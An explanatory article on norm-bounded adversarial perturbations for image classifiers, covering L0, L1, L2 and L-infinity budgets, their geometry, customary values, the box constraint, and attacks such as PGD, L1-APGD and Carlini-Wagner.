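# Norm-bounded perturbations: what L_p budgets mean for images, audio and text

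## What a perturbation budget is

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model err. In most research, the attacker starts with an ordinary input that the model handles correctly, such as a photograph, and alters it slightly. The difference between the altered input and the original is the perturbation, written δ. Without a limit on δ, the task would be trivial, because the attacker could get the label "bus" for a picture of a panda by replacing it with a picture of a bus. Researchers therefore cap the size of δ at a number ε, the perturbation budget. The changes that a given ε allows depend on how researchers measure size, usually with one of a family of measures called the L_p norms.

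Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) give the best-known example in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They took a photograph of a panda that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled correctly. They then moved every number in the image up or down by 0.007, choosing for each number the direction that would increase the classifier's error. GoogLeNet labelled the result a gibbon, though people see the same panda in both images. The 0.007 corresponds to the smallest bit of an ordinary 8-bit image file after GoogLeNet converts the file to real numbers.

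A threat model states the assumptions under which a claim of robustness holds, including who the attacker is and what they can do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides these assumptions into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal may be any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack). In malware detection, the defender may care only about malicious programs that pass as benign. Knowledge ranges from white-box access, where the attacker has the whole model with its parameters, to black-box access, where the attacker can at most send queries and read the answers. The perturbation budget is part of the attacker's capabilities. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds the computing effort an attack requires, which many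 robustness claims leave out.

Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to state a threat model even if they have no interest in security, because without one a claim of robustness is either untestable or trivially false. An attack meant to refute such a claim must also stay within the stated threat model. If researchers claim that a defence withstands changes with an L2 norm of up to 1.5, an attack limited to an L-infinity norm of 0.1 may be informative, but it does not refute the claim.

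### Turning inputs into numbers

We measure a change to an input by subtraction, so the input must first be represented as a list of numbers. A grey-scale image of h by w pixels is a list of h × w brightness values, usually scaled so that 0 is black and 1 is white. A colour image has three values per pixel. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) attacked the Inception v3 classifier, which takes colour images of 299 by 299 pixels, so each input has 268,203 coordinates. Attacks usually treat pixel values as continuous, but image files store whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the attacked image must be rounded at the end. Rounding hardly matters for large perturbations, but it did matter for the very small ones Carlini and Wagner found, and they counted an attack as successful only if it still worked after rounding.

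An audio recording is also a list of numbers, each a sample of the waveform. Software commonly scales these samples to lie between −1 and 1, with silence at 0. At 16,000 samples a second, a common rate for speech, a five-second clip has 80,000 coordinates.

A language model also turns text into a list of numbers, but these numbers are only labels. The model splits the text into tokens, which are items from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each token with its index in that vocabulary. Token 1,501 need not resemble token 1,500, there is no token 1,500.3, and the difference between two indices has no meaning. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) therefore uses "adding δ" to mean different things for different inputs. For images, it means adding pixel values. For text, it means either changing tokens or shifting their embeddings, the vectors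 of real numbers that a model uses to represent tokens.

### The four measures

Write x for the original input and x′ for the altered one, so that δ = x′ − x. The constraint on the attacker is then

‖δ‖_p ≤ ε

and the set of all inputs that satisfy it is the ball around x. For p of 1 or more, the norm of a perturbation with n coordinates is

‖δ‖_p = (|δ₁|^p + |δ₂|^p + … + |δₙ|^p)^(1/p).

Take an image of only four pixels, with values (0.2, 0.9, 0.5, 0.6), and suppose an attacker changes it to (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6). The perturbation is δ = (0.3, −0.4, 0, 0). Its size is:

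- L1, the sum of absolute changes: ‖δ‖₁ = |δ₁| + … + |δₙ| = 0.3 + 0.4 + 0 + 0 = 0.7.
- L2, the Euclidean length: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²) = √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5.
- L-infinity, the largest single change: ‖δ‖_∞ = max(|δ₁|, …, |δₙ|) = 0.4.
- L0, the number of changed coordinates: ‖δ‖₀ = the count of i with δᵢ ≠ 0, here 2.

L0 counts the coordinates that a perturbation changes. The field keeps the norm notation for convenience, but L0 is not a true norm, because a true norm doubles when the perturbation doubles. Doubling δ to (0.6, −0.8, 0, 0) raises L1 to 1.4, L2 to 1.0 and L-infinity to 0.8, but L0 is still 2. The general L_p formula doesn't define L0 either, since its exponent 1/p is undefined at p = 0.

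The doubled perturbation still gives a valid image, with values (0.8, 0.1, 0.5, 0.6). Tripling δ would push the first pixel to 1.1 and the second to −0.3, both outside the valid range of 0 to 1 for pixels. The requirement that x′ stay within the valid range is called the box constraint, and it applies in addition to the budget. The second pixel starts at 0.9, so it can never rise by more than 0.1, whatever ε is.

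"ε = 0.5" therefore means little without the norm and the scale of the input values. The perturbation in the example fits that budget under L2 and L-infinity but exceeds it under L1. An L-infinity budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale is about 0.031 on the 0–1 scale. An L0 budget also depends on how changes are counted. Carlini and Wagner count a colour pixel once if any of its three values changes, while an earlier attack they compare against counts each colour separately and can reach 3 for the same pixel.

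### Two kinds of attack and two scores

An attacker can use a norm in two ways. A fixed-budget attack takes ε as given and looks for the most damaging perturbation inside the ball:

maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε,

where y is the correct label and L, the loss, measures how wrong the model's output is. A minimum-norm attack has no ε. It looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the output:

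minimise ‖δ‖_p subject to C(x + δ) ≠ y,

where C is the model's chosen label. (For a targeted attack the condition becomes C(x + δ) = t, with t the label the attacker wants.) The box constraint holds in both. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, call the results "constrained" and "optimized" perturbations.

For each input, the fixed-budget attack either succeeds or fails at one ε, while the minimum-norm attack gives a distance. The distances are more informative because, once they are known for a whole test set, one can pick any ε and count how many inputs the model misclassifies under a perturbation of that size or smaller. Dong and colleagues build curves of accuracy against ε this way, and for fixed-budget attacks they search over ε to get the same curve. Neither problem has a practical exact solution for a large network, so real attacks approximate.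 Any error makes the model look more robust than it is, for example when an attack misses the worst perturbation in the ball.

How good the approximation can be depends on what the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker uses the model to compute the direction of each change. In a transfer attack, the attacker crafts the example on a substitute model and hopes it also fools the target. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained networks to resist L-infinity perturbations and tested them against both kinds of attack. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, their network kept 46% accuracy under the strongest white-box attack and more than 64% under transfer attacks. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, the figures were above 89% and above 95%.

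A white-box attacker can also use examples transferred from another model, so the true white-box error rate must be at least as high as the error rate on transferred examples. Measured error rates sometimes show the opposite order. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on adversarial examples and found an error rate of 17.9% on examples crafted against that classifier, but 19.6% on examples transferred from an older one. The true white-box error rate was therefore at least 19.6%, and the lower figure reflects a weak attack. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, call this pattern hardness inversion and treat it as a sign of an incomplete evaluation.

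Results are mostly reported as two scores, which do not add up to 100%. Robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that the model still classifies correctly when attacked within the budget. Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attacker achieves their goal. For untargeted attacks, Dong and colleagues count only inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack. Suppose a model labels 900 of 1,000 test images correctly and an attack makes it mislabel 450 of those, while the other 100 stay wrong. Robust accuracy is then 450 out of 1,000, or 45%, and the attack success rate is 450 out of 900, or 50%. For targeted attacks, Dong and colleagues divide by all 1,000 images and count only those that receive the attacker's chosen label, so the success rate may be far lower for the same model.

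The success rate of a minimum-norm attack may not depend on a budget. Carlini and Wagner, for example, count an attack as successful however large the perturbation is. Their attacks succeed every time by this measure, so only the average distance is informative. An average distance is easy to misread when an attack often fails, because it includes only the easy images on which the attack succeeded.

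### How the norms came into use

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They used a minimum-norm attack, which searches for the image closest to the original in L2 distance that the network assigns to a chosen label, with every pixel kept between 0 and 1. In one set of pictures, the network classified every altered image as an ostrich, at an average distortion of 0.0065. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives the practical version, in which the attacker minimises a weighted sum of the squared L2 distance and the loss for the chosen label, adjusting the weight until the distance is as small as possible.

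Goodfellow and colleagues switched to a fixed budget in L-infinity. An 8-bit image discards all differences smaller than 1/255 of its range, and they argued that a classifier's output should not change if no pixel moves by more than the sensor or file can register. Yet these small changes can add up to a large change in the output of a linear model, which multiplies each coordinate by a weight and sums the results. If each of n coordinates moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum shifts by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight. The shift therefore grows with n, even though no coordinate moves by more than ε. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that neural networks are close enough to linear for the same thing to happen.

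Carlini and Wagner then used separate L0, L2 and L-infinity attacks against defensive distillation, a retraining method that had reportedly cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. All three succeeded on 100% of images. On the CIFAR-10 network without the defence, with target labels picked at random, they needed on average 13 changed pixels, an L2 distance of 0.33 and an L-infinity distance of 0.013, respectively. With the defence, these averages rose to 15 pixels, 0.60 and 0.023. The L2 distance nearly doubled, but spread over the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image, it is still a typical change of only about 0.011 each. Carlini and Wagner declined to say which measure was best and left the search for a good one to others. None of the attacks in this early sequence used L1.

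By 2018 the fixed budget had become routine. Gilmer and colleagues found well over fifty papers on defences in which the attacker receives an input drawn from the data and may add any perturbation with an L_p norm up to ε.

### What a budget is for

Those papers use ε for different purposes. One is to keep the change unnoticed. Mądry and colleagues say they choose the allowed set to capture "perceptual similarity" between images, and add that better notions of similarity remain to be found. Gilmer and colleagues doubt that attackers need to go unnoticed. They looked for a real product or system where an attack would have to be indistinguishable from the original and found no compelling example. For example, someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past an automatic copyright filter, but the viewers want the pirate to succeed and put up with cropping or a thick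 border as long as the content survives. Their objection to requiring imperceptibility for security is a good one, though they grant that a less visible attack may last longer before anyone detects it.

A different aim is to keep the correct answer unchanged. Carlini and colleagues say the whole definition rests on the assumption that small changes do not alter the true class and so should not alter the model's answer. This aim can call for a very different number than imperceptibility does, and *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* contains examples of both. The panda's ε was one step of an 8-bit file. For MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues used 0.25, about 64 steps out of 255, which anyone can see. They justify it by unchanged labels rather than imperceptibility, arguing that each MNIST pixel records little more than ink or no ink and that people read the altered digits without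 difficulty.

*RobustBench* (2020), a public benchmark of defences, likewise takes its thresholds from earlier work and assumes that the true label stays the same throughout the ball. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) shows what goes wrong when that assumption fails. Suppose a handwritten 3 lies at distance 4 from an image that people would call an 8, and at distance 6 from another image that is still plainly a 3. If the model is trained to keep its answer within a distance of 3, the harmless change at distance 6 may still fool it, but if it is trained to keep its answer out to 6, it must call the 8 a 3. No single ε avoids both errors, because the norm and human judgement rank the two images differently. The 8 is an invalid adversarial example, meaning an altered input within the budget whose original label people no longer consider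 right.

The remaining aim is comparability, which requires much less of the norm. If everyone tests under the same measure, ε and scale, the scores can be compared whether or not the ball matches anything people perceive. Carlini and colleagues defend L_p budgets largely for this reason. They concede that the threat model is "highly limited" and that passing it does not imply safety against more realistic attackers, but they think a model that fails it will almost certainly fail against those attackers too. A common budget fixes only the space an attack may search, so the comparison can still be misleading if the search is weak. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 proposed defences that later attacks showed to be less robust than first reported.

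## The size and shape of the four budgets

For an image with only two pixels, a perturbation is a point (δ₁, δ₂) in the plane, with the original image at the centre. For ε = 1, the L-infinity ball is a square with corners at (±1, ±1), because each pixel may change by up to 1 regardless of the other. The L2 ball is a disc of radius 1. The L1 ball is a diamond with corners at (±1, 0) and (0, ±1), because the sizes of the two changes may add up to at most 1. The diamond fits inside the disc, and the disc fits inside the square. Their boundaries all meet at the four points where one pixel changes by 1 and the other stays the same.

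With three pixels, the square becomes a cube, the disc a ball, and the diamond an octahedron, which is two pyramids joined at the base. The L1 ball fills half of the square in two dimensions but only a sixth of the cube in three. In d dimensions the fraction is 1/(1 × 2 × … × d), which is practically zero for any real image.

The difference is clearest at the corners, which Croce and Hein (2019) list for any dimension d in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*. The L1 ball has 2d corners, and at each of them a single coordinate has changed by the full ε. The L-infinity ball has 2^d corners, where every coordinate has changed by ε, up or down. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so d = 3,072. That gives 6,144 corners for L1 and a number with 925 digits for L-infinity. For ε = 1, the Euclidean distance from the centre to an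 L-infinity corner is 1.41 in two dimensions, 1.73 in three and 55.4 at d = 3,072. The midpoints of the L1 ball's flat sides get closer to the centre as d increases, from 0.71 in two dimensions to 0.018 at d = 3,072.

### The L0 set

The L0 set is a union of coordinate subspaces, one for each choice of the coordinates that may change, so it looks nothing like a ball. With two pixels and a budget of one change, it consists of the two axes, which form a cross. With three pixels, a budget of one gives the three axes, and a budget of two gives the three planes that each contain two axes. For a CIFAR-10 image, the set consists of 3,072 lines with a budget of one and 4,717,056 planes with a budget of two. L0 itself does not limit how far a point may lie along these lines or planes.

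This set is not convex, so a straight line between two of its points may leave it. For example, the midpoint of (1, 0) and (0, 1) is (0.5, 0.5), which changes two pixels rather than one. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, point out that this makes the worst perturbation harder to search for than under the other three norms. They describe the L1 budget as the tightest convex hull of the L0 budget, which is the smallest convex set that contains it. This is true only if each change is capped, because the hull of two unbounded axes is the whole plane. If each change is at most 1 in size, the hull of the cross is the L1 diamond, whose corners are the cross's four tips.

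L1 is therefore a common but imperfect stand-in for L0. An L1 budget of 12 lets an attacker change 12 values of a CIFAR-10 image from black to full brightness, but it also lets the attacker change all 3,072 values by 1/256 each, which is not sparse.

In the plane, values of p between 0 and 1 give a four-pointed star with sides that curve inwards, a shape between the diamond and the cross. Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Fractional ℓ_p Threat Models*, call these budgets "soft" versions of L0, since the attacker can alter a few pixels completely and others slightly, with slight changes using less of the budget. Like L0, these measures are not true norms. With p = 1/2, the perturbations (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have size 1, but their sum (1, 1) has size (1 + 1)² = 4. Under a true norm, the size of the sum could not exceed 2, the total of the two sizes. Levine and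 Feizi knew of no attacks that used such budgets in practice.

### Inequalities between the norms

For any perturbation with d coordinates,

‖δ‖_∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d ‖δ‖_∞

‖δ‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₁ ≤ √d ‖δ‖₂.

The squared L2 norm is by definition a sum of d squares, so it is at least the largest square and at most d times that square, which gives the first line. For the second line, squaring the L1 norm gives all the terms of the squared L2 norm plus products that cannot be negative, so L1 is at least as large as L2. The upper limit on L1 follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

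Both left-hand inequalities become equalities when only one coordinate changes, since L1, L2 and L-infinity then all equal the size of that change. The right-hand ones become equalities when every coordinate changes by the same amount, up or down. If only k coordinates change, k can replace d. The four-pixel perturbation (0.3, −0.4, 0, 0) changes two pixels, so its L2 norm can be at most √2 × 0.4, or about 0.57, and is actually 0.5. Its L1 norm can be at most √2 × 0.5, or about 0.71, and is actually 0.7, which is close to the limit because the two changes are nearly equal in size.

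The inequalities also settle when one ball contains another. An L2 ball of radius ε₂ contains the whole L-infinity ball of radius ε_∞ if ε₂ is at least √d × ε_∞, and lies wholly inside it if ε₂ is no larger than ε_∞. Between those values each ball sticks out of the other. Croce and Hein state the general condition: for p < q, neither ball contains the other when

ε_q < ε_p < d^(1/p − 1/q) ε_q.

The exponent is 1/2 for L1 against L2 and for L2 against L-infinity, and 1 for L1 against L-infinity.

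### The customary budgets on a small image

For CIFAR-10, researchers usually allow 8/255 in L-infinity, 0.5 in L2 and 12 in L1, with values scaled from 0 to 1. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, use these values. Here are four perturbations, each measured in all four ways:

| Perturbation | L0 (colour values) | L1 | L2 | L-infinity | Within the budget for |
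|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value changes by 8/255 | 3,072 | 96.4 | 1.74 | 0.031 | L-infinity only |
| One value changes by 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | L1 and L2 |
| Every value changes by 0.009 | 3,072 | 27.7 | 0.5 | 0.009 | L2 and L-infinity |
| Twelve values change by 1 | 12 | 12 | 3.46 | 1 | L1 only |

None of the L-infinity, L2 and L1 balls contains another. The first row is a corner of the L-infinity ball, and it is more than three times the L2 budget and eight times the L1 budget. The second row is within the L2 budget but changes one value by sixteen times what L-infinity allows. The third row shows that the L2 ball is not inside the L1 ball, and the fourth shows that the L1 ball is not inside either of the others.

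Almost every point of the L-infinity ball, not only its corners, lies outside both of the other balls. If each of the 3,072 values changes by a random amount between −8/255 and 8/255, the typical L2 norm is 8/255 × √(3,072/3), or about 1.0, and the typical L1 norm is about 48. The three balls do overlap, since an attacker can change 254 values by 8/255 and stay within all three budgets, but in practice attacks end up outside the overlap. In 2019, Croce and Hein attacked ordinarily trained networks on four image datasets under L1 and under L-infinity, with smaller budgets (2 and 2/255 on CIFAR-10). None of the adversarial examples from the L1 attack lay in the L-infinity ball, and none from the L-infinity attack lay in the L1 ball.

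The inequalities also limit how much a guarantee under one norm implies under another. If no L-infinity change of up to 8/255 alters a model's answer, it follows only that the answer is safe from L2 changes of up to 8/255, a sixteenth of the usual L2 budget. A guarantee of 0.5 in L2 covers L-infinity changes of up to 0.009, or 2.3 steps in an 8-bit pixel value.

Guarantees for both an L1 radius of 12 and an L-infinity radius of 8/255 imply more than either does alone, but they still don't cover an L2 ball of radius 0.5. The perturbation with the smallest L2 norm outside both balls changes one value by slightly more than 8/255 and divides the rest of the L1 allowance equally among the other 3,071 values. Its L2 norm is about 0.22.

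The guarantee is stronger for a linear classifier because its decision boundary is flat. If both balls lie on one side of the boundary, so does their convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of their points. By Croce and Hein's formula, the hull contains an L2 ball of radius 0.614 (they print 0.6178), which is larger than the customary 0.5. They conjecture that the guarantee holds approximately for neural networks, whose boundaries are not flat. The radius of the L2 ball inside the hull does not depend on the dimension, while that of the L2 ball inside the union of the two balls shrinks as the dimension grows. The first radius can be up to 3.8 times the second for an MNIST digit, which has 784 pixels, and up to 5.3 times for a CIFAR-10 image.

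### Larger images and other scales

Classifiers usually take photographs from ImageNet, a large collection in a thousand classes, as colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, so d = 150,528. Changing every value by 4/255, the usual L-infinity budget for ImageNet, gives an L2 norm of about 6.1 and an L1 norm of about 2,361. This L2 norm is three and a half times the one that 8/255 gives on a CIFAR-10 image, even though each value changes half as much. Croce and Hein pair 4/255 with an L2 budget of 2 and an L1 budget of 255, and again none of the balls contains another. An L2 budget of 2 allows four values to change from black to full brightness, or every value to change by 1.3 steps of an 8-bit file. An L1 budget of 255 allows 255 values to change from black to full brightness, or every value to change by less than half a step, which would disappear when the values are rounded to whole steps.

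Enlarging a CIFAR-10 image and its perturbation to 224 by 224, by repeating each pixel 49 times, shows the effect of dimension alone. The perturbation's L-infinity norm stays the same, but its L2 norm grows by a factor of 7, and its L1 norm and L0 count grow by a factor of 49. To allow the same change per value, an L2 budget of 0.5 would have to become 3.5 and an L1 budget of 12 would have to become 588. Since the L-infinity budget falls by half between the two datasets, halving these budgets as well gives 1.75 and 294, not far from the 2 and 255 that Croce and Hein use.

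But they did not choose the budgets that way. They chose 2 because their models kept about 40% robust accuracy at that size, and with budgets of 255 and 4/255, the L2 ball inside the convex hull has a radius of almost exactly 2.

On the 0–255 scale, the CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5 in L2 becomes 127.5 and the budget of 12 in L1 becomes 3,060. Under the L1 budget, an attacker who edits an 8-bit file can distribute up to 3,060 one-level changes over the image's 3,072 values.

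Published papers sometimes give the wrong size for a budget. In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein (2021) retested a model developed by Madaan and colleagues, who had given an L1 budget of 2000/255, or about 7.8. When Croce and Hein asked, they learned that the reported robust accuracy of 55.0% was for a budget of 12. In their own tests, the model's robust accuracy was 60.6% at a budget of 8 and 51.9% at 12, a difference of almost nine points.

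To interpret an ε, one therefore needs to know the number of dimensions as well as the norm and the scale. Even when all three are fixed, the customary value can differ between papers. Zhong and colleagues give 24 rather than 12 as the common L1 value for CIFAR-10, and they use it as a training budget.

The part of the input that the norm measures also matters. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers that cut an image into patches, and applies the budget to each patch separately. This changes nothing for L-infinity, but under L2 the total perturbation of a 196-patch image could be √196 = 14 times as large as the stated budget.

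### How the box constraint cuts the balls

The box constraint leaves the attacker only the part of the ball where every value lies between 0 and 1. Croce and Hein illustrate this in *Mind the Box* with three pixels. They draw the octahedron of radius 1 around a random point of the unit cube and keep only the part inside the cube, which cuts off the octahedron's corners and leaves a quite different shape.

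The effect is strongest for L1 because its budget is much larger than the range of a single value. At ε = 12, each corner of the ball changes one value by 12, but no value can change by more than 1, so the box removes all 6,144 corners. The loss is milder for L2 at ε = 0.5, since every value can move by 0.5 in at least one direction. For L-infinity at 8/255, the box restricts only values within eight steps of black or full brightness. On a digit image with a black background, most values can only go up, which halves the range of changes allowed for each but leaves the largest possible change at 8/255.

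The box also makes L1 perturbations less sparse than they would be with the L1 ball alone. In a linear model with one weight for each value, the most damaging L1 perturbation without the box spends the entire budget on the value with the largest weight. With the box, the attacker must push that value to its limit, then do the same to the value with the next largest weight, and so on until the changes add up to 12, which takes at least 12 values. If the pixel values are random, each has on average only half the range left in the direction the attacker wants, and Croce and Hein calculate that the expected number of changed values exceeds 2ε, or 24. L1 attacks that account for the box only after enforcing the L1 budget search only part of the permitted set.

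Under an L0 budget, only the box limits how much each colour value can change. Zhong and colleagues test their models on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 20 pixels, which lets an attacker change up to 60 colour values by as much as 1 each. The L1 norm of the change can then reach 60 and the L2 norm 7.7, or 5 and 15 times the usual budgets. Changing every pixel by one 8-bit step is within the L2 and L-infinity budgets but would need an L0 budget of all 1,024 pixels.

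### Counting pixels or colour values

Zhong and colleagues count pixels in their L0 budgets. They train against changes to 120 pixels, which they note corresponds to an L0 norm of 360 when each colour counts separately. A budget of 360 values is much looser than a budget of 120 pixels. It permits any change to 120 pixels, but it also lets an attacker change 360 different pixels by altering only the red value of each.

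A budget of 20 is more restrictive when it counts colour values instead of pixels. If it counts pixels, an attacker can give 20 of them any colour. If it counts colour values, the attacker can still change 20 pixels, but can fully control the colour of only six, because each pixel has three values.

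## How attacks spend each budget

The effect of a norm on a perturbation is easiest to see when the loss is linear in the input. For small changes, any smooth network comes close to this:

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + w₁δ₁ + … + wₙδₙ,

where w is the gradient, so wᵢ is the rate at which the loss rises as coordinate i rises. The attacker wants the δ within the budget that makes the sum largest. This δ is the steepest step, and it differs by norm:

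- L-infinity: δ = ε·sign(w). Every coordinate moves by ε in whichever direction raises the loss, and the loss rises by ε‖w‖₁.
- L2: δ = ε·w/‖w‖₂. The changes are proportional to the gradient, and the loss rises by ε‖w‖₂.
- L1: the coordinate with the largest |wᵢ| moves by ε and the others stay the same. The loss rises by ε‖w‖_∞.

Under L-infinity, each coordinate has its own allowance, so the attacker raises the loss most by using all of every allowance. Under L1, the coordinates share one allowance. Spending a unit of it on coordinate i raises the loss by |wᵢ|, where wᵢ is the gradient at that coordinate, so all of it should go to the coordinate with the largest |wᵢ|. L2 also has a shared allowance, but it counts squares, so the first small change to a coordinate uses little of the allowance and each further change of the same size uses more. The attacker therefore does best to spread the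 change in proportion to the gradient.

Here are the three steps for an input of four pixels with gradient w = (0.1, −0.7, 0.2, 0.05):

| Budget | Steepest step | Rise in loss | Share from the second pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, ε = 0.1 | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.105 | 67% |
| L2, ε = 0.2 | (0.027, −0.190, 0.054, 0.014) | 0.147 | 90% |
| L1, ε = 0.4 | (0, −0.4, 0, 0) | 0.28 | 100% |

The loss increases more down the table because the budgets get larger. In four dimensions, the L-infinity ball of radius 0.1 lies inside the L2 ball of radius 0.2, which lies inside the L1 ball of radius 0.4. The last column depends on the norm rather than the size of the budget, and it shows why the perturbations look the way they do. An L-infinity step changes every value of an image by the same small amount, which gives faint noise everywhere. An L2 step gives uneven noise, stronger where the classifier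 is more sensitive. An L1 step gives a few strong dots. *Adversarial Robustness Assessment* (Kotyan and Vargas, 2019) describes L0 attacks as changing a few pixels strongly, L-infinity attacks as changing all pixels slightly, and L1 and L2 attacks as a mix of the two.

### Projected gradient descent

Goodfellow and colleagues made their panda example with a single L-infinity step. But networks are only roughly linear, so a gradient computed at the original image becomes less accurate as the image changes. Carlini and Wagner compared one large step with many small ones, using random target labels and allowing each method whatever ε it needed. The single step reached the target label on 51% of CIFAR-10 images and 2% of ImageNet images, while repeated small steps reached it on 100% and 99%.

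Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to take repeated steps without exceeding the budget. (The name comes from minimisation, though the attacker here climbs the loss.) It often starts from a random point in the ball and then repeats three operations:

1. Compute the gradient at the current image and take a small step in the steepest direction for the norm.
2. If the total perturbation now exceeds the budget, replace it with the nearest perturbation that does not. This is the projection.
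3. Clip every pixel to the range 0 to 1.

Suppose the steps so far add up to δ = (0.3, −0.4, 0.1, 0). For an L-infinity budget of 0.1, the projection limits the size of each change to 0.1, giving (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0). For an L2 budget of 0.2, it shrinks every change by the same factor, giving (0.118, −0.157, 0.039, 0). For an L1 budget of 0.4, it subtracts the same amount, here 0.15, from the size of every change and sets any change smaller than that to zero, giving (0.15, −0.25, 0, 0). The third pixel's change is now zero, so the L1 projection can make a perturbation sparser even when the step was not sparse. An L0 projection keeps the k largest changes, where k is the budget, and sets the rest to zero.

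For L-infinity, projecting the perturbation onto the budget and then clipping the image to the valid pixel range gives the nearest permitted image, because both steps treat each pixel separately. For L2 and L1, the result is permitted but may not be the nearest, because clipping one pixel frees part of the shared budget and neither step redistributes it.

### L1 attacks that account for the box

Croce and Hein showed in *Mind the Box* that an L1 attack can leave much of its budget unused if it projects onto the L1 ball and then clips pixels to the range [0, 1]. For example, an attack on the four-pixel image (0.2, 0.9, 0.5, 0.6) with an L1 budget of 0.5 might take steps that would raise the second pixel by 0.6 and the third by 0.5. Projecting onto the L1 ball reduces these changes to 0.3 and 0.2. Clipping then cuts the second pixel's change to 0.1, because that pixel starts at 0.9, so the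 attack uses only 0.3 of its budget. The exact projection onto the part of the ball within the pixel range changes the second pixel by 0.1 and the third by 0.4, which uses the full budget.

Earlier L1 versions of PGD used the two-stage approximation. Croce and Hein prove that this approximation never gives a larger L1 perturbation than the exact projection and, under weak conditions, gives a strictly smaller one. The exact projection takes about the same time, which grows as d log d, where d is the number of dimensions.

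Moving one coordinate at a time is too slow for an attack of 100 iterations, so SLIDE, an L1 version of PGD by Tramèr and Boneh, moves the 1% of coordinates with the largest gradients, about 31 on a CIFAR-10 image. Croce and Hein partly justify this by showing that, for random pixel values and ε = 12, the box constraint makes the steepest step change more than 24 values on average. That figure comes from an exact formula, and they also prove a simpler lower bound of (⌊3ε⌋ + 1)/2, where ⌊3ε⌋ is 3ε rounded down, which gives 18.5 here. The best number of coordinates to move depends on the image's pixels and the gradient, so no fixed percentage suits every case.

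Their attack, L1-APGD, therefore adjusts how many coordinates it moves as it runs. It starts with a fifth of all coordinates (614 on CIFAR-10), then repeatedly resets the number to two thirds of the number changed in the best perturbation so far. By the last iterations, the average is close to 2ε, although the method doesn't require this. The attack also spends the first 60% of its iterations in larger balls, of radius 3ε and then 2ε, before moving to the permitted one. It does this because the most damaging points tend to lie on the edges and flat faces of the permitted ball, which are hard to find from inside it but lie in the interior of a larger one.

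SLIDE and L1-APGD were each run for 100 iterations with an L1 budget of 12 on the same CIFAR-10 model, trained by Augustin and colleagues. The model's robust accuracy was 48.8% under SLIDE and 37.1% under L1-APGD, so SLIDE's weaker search made the model look almost twelve points more robust. Published figures had also been too high. Maini and colleagues reported 54.0% and 53.0% for two models trained against several norms at once, but Croce and Hein found 46.8% and 46.5% when they combined L1-APGD with two other attacks.

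The figures for two other models fell much further. Xu and Yang had reported 59.6% for theirs, and the combined attack reduced it to 7.6%. For a model by Kim and colleagues, which Croce and Hein had to retrain from the published code, the figure fell from 81.2% to 15.1%. Most of these gaps came from weak original evaluations rather than the faulty projection, because an older L1 attack that does not use PGD already brought the two models down to 7.8% and 15.7% when given enough restarts.

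Weak L1 attacks also hampered training. When Maini and colleagues trained a network on L1 perturbations from ordinary PGD, it was less than 8% robust at a budget of 12. Croce and Hein trained one with L1-APGD that was about 60% robust under the strongest attacks they tried. They suspect that ordinary PGD changes nearly the same number of values every time, and that the network learns to resist only those perturbations, but they did not test this.

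### Penalties in place of a budget

A minimum-norm attack has no ball to project onto. Like Szegedy and colleagues before them, Carlini and Wagner minimise a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and a term for failure:

minimise ‖δ‖_p + c·f(x + δ),

where f is zero once the model gives the attacker's target label and positive until then. In their L2 attack, the first term is the squared norm. The constant c sets how much failure costs. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. With c above 1 it always succeeded, but the perturbations were larger than necessary. The attack therefore searches for the smallest c that works. In 70% of cases this gave a distance within 5% of the best that any c produced, and in 98% of cases within 30%.

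The choice of f matters too. Carlini and Wagner tried seven versions, and among the best was

f(x′) = max(max over i ≠ t of Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ, 0),

where t is the target label and Z gives the logits, the raw scores that a network computes before turning them into probabilities. This f measures how far the target's score is behind the highest other score. With cross-entropy, the loss that researchers normally use for training, the average L2 distance was about a quarter larger. They attribute this to the way probabilities behave. Near the original image, the gradient averaged about one millionth, while at the closest adversarial example it averaged one half. A value of c large enough to get the search moving is therefore far too large later on, when it makes the search ignore the size of the perturbation. Logits change almost linearly between the two images, so one value of c can serve throughout.

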